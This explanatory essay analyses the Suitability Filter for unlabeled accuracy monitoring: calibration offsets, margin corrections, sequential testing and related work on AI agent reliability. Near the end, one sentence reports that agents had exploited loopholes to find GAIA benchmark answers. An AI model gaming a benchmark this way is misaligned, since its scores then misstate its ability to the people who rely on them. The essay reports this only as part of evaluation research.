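Let k be the fraction of the true drop that the filter sees, here 0.6. If the true drop is d, the estimated drop is k × d, and with enough data the filter returns SUITABLE whenever

k × d < m, or equivalently d < m/k.

With a margin of zero, k makes no difference as long as it is positive. A drop of 10 points looks like 6, a drop of 2 looks like 1.2, and both are still drops, so INCONCLUSIVE is the right verdict and the filter gives it. The main experiments thus test whether the filter gets the direction of the change right. They hardly test whether it gets the size right. (The logit standard deviation failed even this easier test because its k was in effect negative.)

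The size of k matters whenever the margin is above zero. If k is 0.6 and the user sets a margin of 5 points, the filter in effect allows a true drop of up to 5/0.6, or 8.3 points. It will estimate a true drop of 7 points as 4.2 and pass the classifier. A larger sample makes this error more likely, because it reduces the uncertainty around the 4.2-point estimate.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the fraction may differ between shifts. But the pattern fits the raised false positive rate that the researchers found when they set the margin at 5 points. Their plots of this problem cover 6,300 cases (30 shifted folds × 15 × 14), so the earlier caution about reusing the same folds applies here too.

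It would be a mistake to put this down to something peculiar to satellite images.

 

Amoukou and colleagues found a similar problem with photographs of celebrities. Their classifier did poorly on men with blond hair, and after about 5,000 photographs they began to feed it many more photographs of such men. A monitor that tracked the average of the true errors detected the change quickly. The same monitor detected it much later when it used estimated errors.

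They then compared averaging with their own method, which counts inputs with high estimated errors. Across more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the averaging monitor detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. The counting monitor detected 83%, with 11% false alarms. On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, averaging detected 1% of the harmful shifts and counting detected 48%. Their error estimators were weak and used no logits, so the filter may well do better than their averaging monitor. But the filter also uses an average, and nobody seems to have tested whether counting would improve it.

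### Missing comparisons

Pouget and colleagues compare the filter with no other method, on the grounds that no baselines exist. No earlier method returned a non-inferiority verdict with a margin in points of accuracy, but it would have been easy to build a baseline from existing methods. Garg and colleagues had already estimated accuracy without labels on all three datasets, using similar networks. The table gives the average error of four methods in percentage points, after the researchers calibrated the networks on labeled data from the original setting.

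| Method | FMoW | RxRx1 | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 4.8 | 11.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 4.5 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Disagreement between two networks | 5.7 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 2.7 | 4.6 | 7.1 |

The filter's test could use the last method directly. Each input would count as 1 if its confidence is above the threshold and as 0 otherwise, and Welch's test would compare the two averages with the same margin. This baseline needs one signal and no correctness estimator, so the filter's added complexity would be hard to justify if it could not beat the baseline.

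Of the methods in the first two rows, average confidence uses the network's mean confidence on the new data as its estimate of accuracy. The difference of confidences starts from the known accuracy on the old data and subtracts the fall in confidence, so an overestimate common to both datasets cancels, as it does in the filter. This cut the error from 12.8 points to 4.5 on FMoW but didn't help on RxRx1 or CivilComments, which suggests that the cancellation depends heavily on the dataset.

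The errors are also large compared with the margins a user might want. Even the best method was off by an average of 2.7 points on FMoW, nearly all of a 3-point margin. When Garg and colleagues tested image classifiers on kinds of animals and objects missing from the training data, such as new breeds within a known class, the best method's average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points.

A later overview by Nguyen and colleagues, who also work at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, covers six earlier methods but not the Suitability Filter. No independent replication of the FMoW experiments seems to have appeared.

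The most similar later work is *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), which monitors safety classifiers that decide whether a language model's answers are safe to show. Like the Suitability Filter, it estimates the probability that each verdict is right and monitors those estimates for signs of drift. It uses the classifier's internal state instead of its logits, with one estimator for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. Using two estimators produced more correct final decisions than using one in all 60 paired comparisons. Sandoval and Topcu also simulated a deployment in which they gradually added ten kinds of harmful material that were absent from the estimators' training data. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up about 11.5% of the traffic.

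Their result points to a weakness the filter may have on data like CivilComments. All twelve of its signals stay the same if the class names are swapped, so the correctness estimator gives the same estimate for a "toxic" prediction as for a "harmless" one made with equal confidence. Suppose a classifier is correct on 95% of the comments it calls harmless and 70% of those it calls toxic, with the same confidence in both. If the share it calls toxic rises from 10% to 40%, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 85%, but the filter's estimate doesn't change.

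## What it takes for a verdict to count as an assurance

When run at a 5% significance level, the filter's test has at most a 5% chance of passing a classifier whose estimated accuracy has dropped by more than the margin. The bank needs that limit to hold for true accuracy, and Pouget and colleagues prove that it can if the bank knows how far off the estimates are.

### The guarantee

The calibration offset, δ, is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy. If the estimator's probabilities average 80% in the long run and the classifier is right 78% of the time, δ is 0.02. The offset is δ_test in the original setting and δ_u in the new one, so the true accuracies are μ_test − δ_test and μ_u − δ_u.

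The classifier is unsuitable if its true accuracy has dropped by more than m:

μ_u − δ_u < μ_test − δ_test − m.

Moving the offsets to the right-hand side gives

μ_u < μ_test − m′, where m′ = m + δ_test − δ_u.

This is the filter's usual null hypothesis, with m′ in place of m. If the bank tests with m′ at the 5% level, it will pass an unsuitable classifier at most 5% of the time. If the two offsets are equal, they cancel and m′ = m.

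The proof also assumes that the two samples are independent and normally distributed. Probabilities between 0 and 1 aren't normally distributed, but averages of hundreds of them nearly are. Dependence is the bigger worry, for example if most of the 1,000 new applications came through two or three brokers.

Anyone who implements the correction should check the sign of δ. Definition 4.1 in the paper defines δ as true accuracy minus estimated accuracy, while Lemma 4.3 uses the reverse. The result for m′ holds with the lemma's sign. With the other sign, overestimating accuracy on the user data would widen the margin when it should narrow it.

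The definition also requires δ to be much smaller than 1, but the derivation never uses this. Every estimator has some offset on every distribution, so the guarantee depends on what the bank knows about the offsets. Pouget and colleagues state that without them there is no guarantee on the false positive rate. A reliable upper limit on the difference between the offsets would be enough. If the bank knew that δ_u exceeded δ_test by at most 2 points, it could safely test with a margin of 1 point instead of 3. But it can't establish such a limit from unlabeled applications alone.

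### Why covariate shift is not enough

The estimator can lose calibration under covariate shift, even though each input keeps its old label probabilities. This is because the estimator receives only the twelve signals, and inputs with the same signals can differ in how often the classifier gets them right.

Suppose the bank's past loans are an even mix of two kinds. The estimator's probabilities average 0.80 for each kind, but the classifier gets 90% of the first kind right and 70% of the second. True and estimated accuracy are both 80% overall, so δ_test is zero. In the new region, all applications are of the second kind. Only the mix of the two kinds has changed, so this is pure covariate shift. True accuracy falls to 70%, estimated accuracy stays at 80%, and δ_u is 0.10.

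Suppose the margin is 3 points, there are 2,000 test loans, and the standard deviation is 0.20 in both datasets. The filter would then return SUITABLE for about 43% of samples of 100 applications and about 99% of samples of 1,000.

The filter needs a stronger condition than covariate shift. It is enough that inputs with the same signals are equally likely to be classified correctly in both settings, and that the estimator has learned those probabilities accurately. The overestimates on satellite images suggest that real shifts can violate these conditions.

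Pouget and colleagues describe one case where a better estimator could help: when the new population is a subgroup of the old one. They suggest multicalibration, which calibrates an estimator within each of many subgroups as well as overall. If the second kind of loan were one of those subgroups, the estimator's probabilities for it would have to average 0.70, and the filter would register the full drop.

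The bank would need labeled examples of that subgroup. If the twelve signals don't distinguish the two kinds of loan, it would also have to give the estimator other information, such as the applicant's age or credit history. This approach suits CivilComments, where every group appears in the training data. The classifier's accuracy there ranges from about 77% on comments that mention white people to about 93% on comments that mention Christians. Multicalibration doesn't help with applicants unlike any the bank has lent to before.

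### Correcting the margin with labels

For other cases, Pouget and colleagues propose that the model's owner periodically collect a small labeled dataset from a potential user. For each example, the owner takes the estimator's probability and subtracts 1 if the classifier was right or 0 if it was wrong. The average of these differences, Δ_u, is an estimate of δ_u. The same calculation on the test data gives Δ_test, and the corrected margin is m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_u.

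In the earlier worked example, estimated accuracy was 80% on 2,000 test loans and 78.5% on 1,000 new applications, and the verdict with a 3-point margin was SUITABLE. Suppose labels now show that the estimate was 4 points too high on the new applications and correct on the test data. The corrected margin is 0.03 + 0 − 0.04 = −0.01, so a SUITABLE verdict would require estimated accuracy to be at least a point higher on the new applications than on the test data. The t statistic falls from 1.81 to about −3.0, and the verdict becomes INCONCLUSIVE. That is the right result if the 4-point figure is accurate, because true accuracy on the new applications is then 74.5%, a drop of 5.5 points.

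But with few labels, the 4-point figure is very uncertain. In this example, the differences between probability and outcome have a standard deviation of about 0.38. With 100 labels, the standard error of Δ_u is therefore about 3.8 points, which is larger than the margin. A 95% confidence interval for the overestimate runs from about −3 to 11 points.

The paper's formula uses m′ in the test as if it were exact. Suppose the true drop is 3 points, right at the limit. If the bank corrects the margin with 100 labels and ignores the error in the correction, it will get SUITABLE about 36% of the time instead of 5%.

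There is a standard way to account for this error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few true measurements. Applied to the bank, their estimate of accuracy is the estimator's average over the unlabeled applications, minus its average error on the labeled ones. This is the same correction that Pouget and colleagues make, but the standard error includes both samples:

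√(s²_diff/n + s²_u/N).

Here n is the number of labeled applications, N is the number of unlabeled ones, and s_diff is the standard deviation of the differences between probability and outcome. With 100 labels and 1,000 unlabeled applications, the estimate is 74.5%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 82%. The labels alone would give an interval from about 66% to 83%.

In this example, the estimator thus helps about as much as 30 extra labels would. It doesn't help more because its probabilities explain only about a quarter of the variation in whether the classifier is right. Even if accuracy had not changed, the bank would need about 550 labels for an even chance of a SUITABLE verdict at a 3-point margin, compared with about 630 without the estimator. A better estimator would save more labels, but the bank would still have to collect some.

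*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version with an adjustable weight on the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. The best weight is zero if the predictions are useless.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies the idea to monitoring. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images and gave the monitor one labeled and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at around step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm. To limit false SUITABLE verdicts instead of false alarms, the bank would have to reverse the hypotheses.

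To get labels for the correction, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of applicants, including some it would normally refuse. An offset measured in one region may not hold in another. Pouget and colleagues used the uncorrected margin in their main experiments because labels may be unavailable and a small sample may not represent later users.

### Using the filter repeatedly

Pouget and colleagues suggest that suitability filters could support auditable service-level agreements, contracts in which a vendor promises a level of performance. A vendor might promise the bank that accuracy will stay within 3 points of the test result. A SUITABLE verdict on March's applications is evidence about March, so the contract would also have to specify when the verdict expires.

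Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose terms of this kind for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Under their draft, a bank would make a falsifiable claim about an agent, with an expiry date and a list of changes that void the claim, such as a new version of the underlying model. They also distinguish among claims an institution only asserts, claims it has tested itself, and claims an independent assessor has tested. A contract based on the filter could borrow all of this, but it would also need the reverse test to show that the vendor had broken its promise.

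If the bank runs the filter every month, some SUITABLE verdicts will be false by chance. To limit the expected share of false verdicts among the SUITABLE ones, *Suitability Filter* suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values and applies a stricter threshold to the smaller ones. With two tests at 5%, the thresholds are 0.025 for the smaller p-value and 0.05 for the larger.

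This is awkward for a contract, because February's data could force the bank to withdraw January's verdict. A p-value of 0.04 in January would earn a SUITABLE verdict on its own, but if February's p-value were 0.50, neither month would pass.

If the bank instead keeps adding applications to the same sample, it needs to correct for testing that sample repeatedly. Clinical researchers use group sequential designs, which set a threshold for each planned test. Pouget and colleagues recommend two of these designs, O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock, but the formulas in their appendix are not the standard ones.

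According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, Pocock's design uses the same critical value at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's critical value is inversely proportional to the square root of the information collected so far, so with five equally spaced looks the first is √5 times the last. In both designs, statisticians scale the critical values so that the total false positive rate over all looks is α. The table compares the p-value thresholds for five looks at α = 5%. The standard thresholds are for two-sided tests and come from *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, except for the first O'Brien–Fleming value, which is derived from the √5 rule.

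| Design | First look | Last look |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming, authors' formula | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, standard | about 0.000005 | about 0.04 |
| Pocock, authors' formula | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pocock, standard | about 0.016 | about 0.016 |

The Suitability Filter's O'Brien–Fleming formula is α_k = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/(n − k + 1)) for look k of n. At the first look, this equals the Šidák level, which *Robustness of testing procedures for confirmatory subpopulation analyses* describes as exact for independent tests. The formula then relaxes the threshold until the last look uses the full 5%. That look alone can produce 5% false positives, so any additional ones from earlier looks push the total higher. With five looks, it could reach about 11%.

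The Pocock formula in the appendix has a stray minus sign. With the sign removed, the formula divides α by the number of looks. That is safe but stricter than necessary, because successive looks share data. A bank that plans several looks should take its thresholds from standard statistical software.

None of these procedures corrects the calibration offset. In the example with two kinds of loan, the p-values would be tiny every month, so the filter would keep passing a classifier that had lost 10 points of accuracy.

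The offset is also a problem for the paper's proposed fairness check, an equivalence test of whether accuracy is similar across groups. The test uses two one-sided tests to show that the difference is within a margin in either direction. But if the two kinds of loan came from two groups of applicants, both groups would have an estimated accuracy of 80%. With enough data, the test would find them equivalent even though their true accuracies differed by 20 points. Where the bank has labels for both groups, it should compare their true accuracies directly.

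### Label shift, rare failures and dishonesty

Pouget and colleagues exclude label shift and other changes in the relation between inputs and labels. In a recession, for instance, the same kinds of people may apply for loans but more of them default. The classifier's outputs, and so its estimated accuracy, would stay the same.

The filter can also pass a classifier that has become much less accurate for a small group. If accuracy falls by 50 points for 5% of applicants and stays the same for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, which is within the bank's margin. Rabanser and his coauthors open their paper with the needs of safety-critical fields but acknowledge that the filter doesn't address applications where individual or worst-case errors matter most.

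Suitability Filter also assumes that both parties are honest and provide representative data, since a user who wants a suitable model has no reason to cheat. The assumption is reasonable for a bank checking its own classifier, but less so for a service-level agreement with money at stake. A vendor could lower the standard the classifier has to meet on the user's data by choosing unusually difficult test data, and a customer who wants a refund could submit unusually difficult cases. Cryptographic audits such as Confidential Guardian can check a model's calibration without revealing the model, but only on the reference data used in the audit.

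### Rabanser's wider work on reliability

In his thesis, Rabanser traces several failures of uncertainty estimates to a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is used on. One of his proposals is to test for changes in the model's intermediate representations, the values it computes before its output. This could in principle distinguish the two kinds of loan even if their logits look alike, though the bank would still need labels to measure the classifier's accuracy on each.

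He also asks whether suitability filters could help people choose language models, write prompts for them or decide on further training. People often use language models in fields that the training data cover poorly, and they may not know which fields those are.

Rabanser's next major project was about AI agents. As Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan recount in *New Paper*, he joined the other two as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate, and they set out to measure the agents' reliability. In the resulting paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran agents on tasks with known answers. They did not estimate accuracy on unlabeled data or test it against a margin, so the paper does not extend the filter's test.

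They argue that the share of tasks an agent completes is a poor guide to whether people can depend on it. They draw on fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics in total.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same |
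| Robustness | Whether success rates hold up after tool failures, changes in data formats and rewording of instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is calibrated and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

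The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. They mainly found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose substantially. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely noticeable on GAIA. Calibration improved clearly, but on GAIA the newer models were generally no better at separating their successes from their failures.

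The size of this gap depends partly on how the researchers calculate overall reliability. They average consistency, predictability and robustness, and leave out safety so that good average behavior cannot hide rare disasters. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, robustness is already between 0.84 and 0.99 for every model, so it has little room to improve. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 and accounts for most of the differences in overall reliability. The low consistency scores are stronger evidence of a lasting problem, because they range only from 0.69 to 0.84 even though accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%.

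The final version of the study added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. The researchers also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had given zero to every task without a unanimous result, and closed several loopholes that had let agents find the GAIA answers. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.
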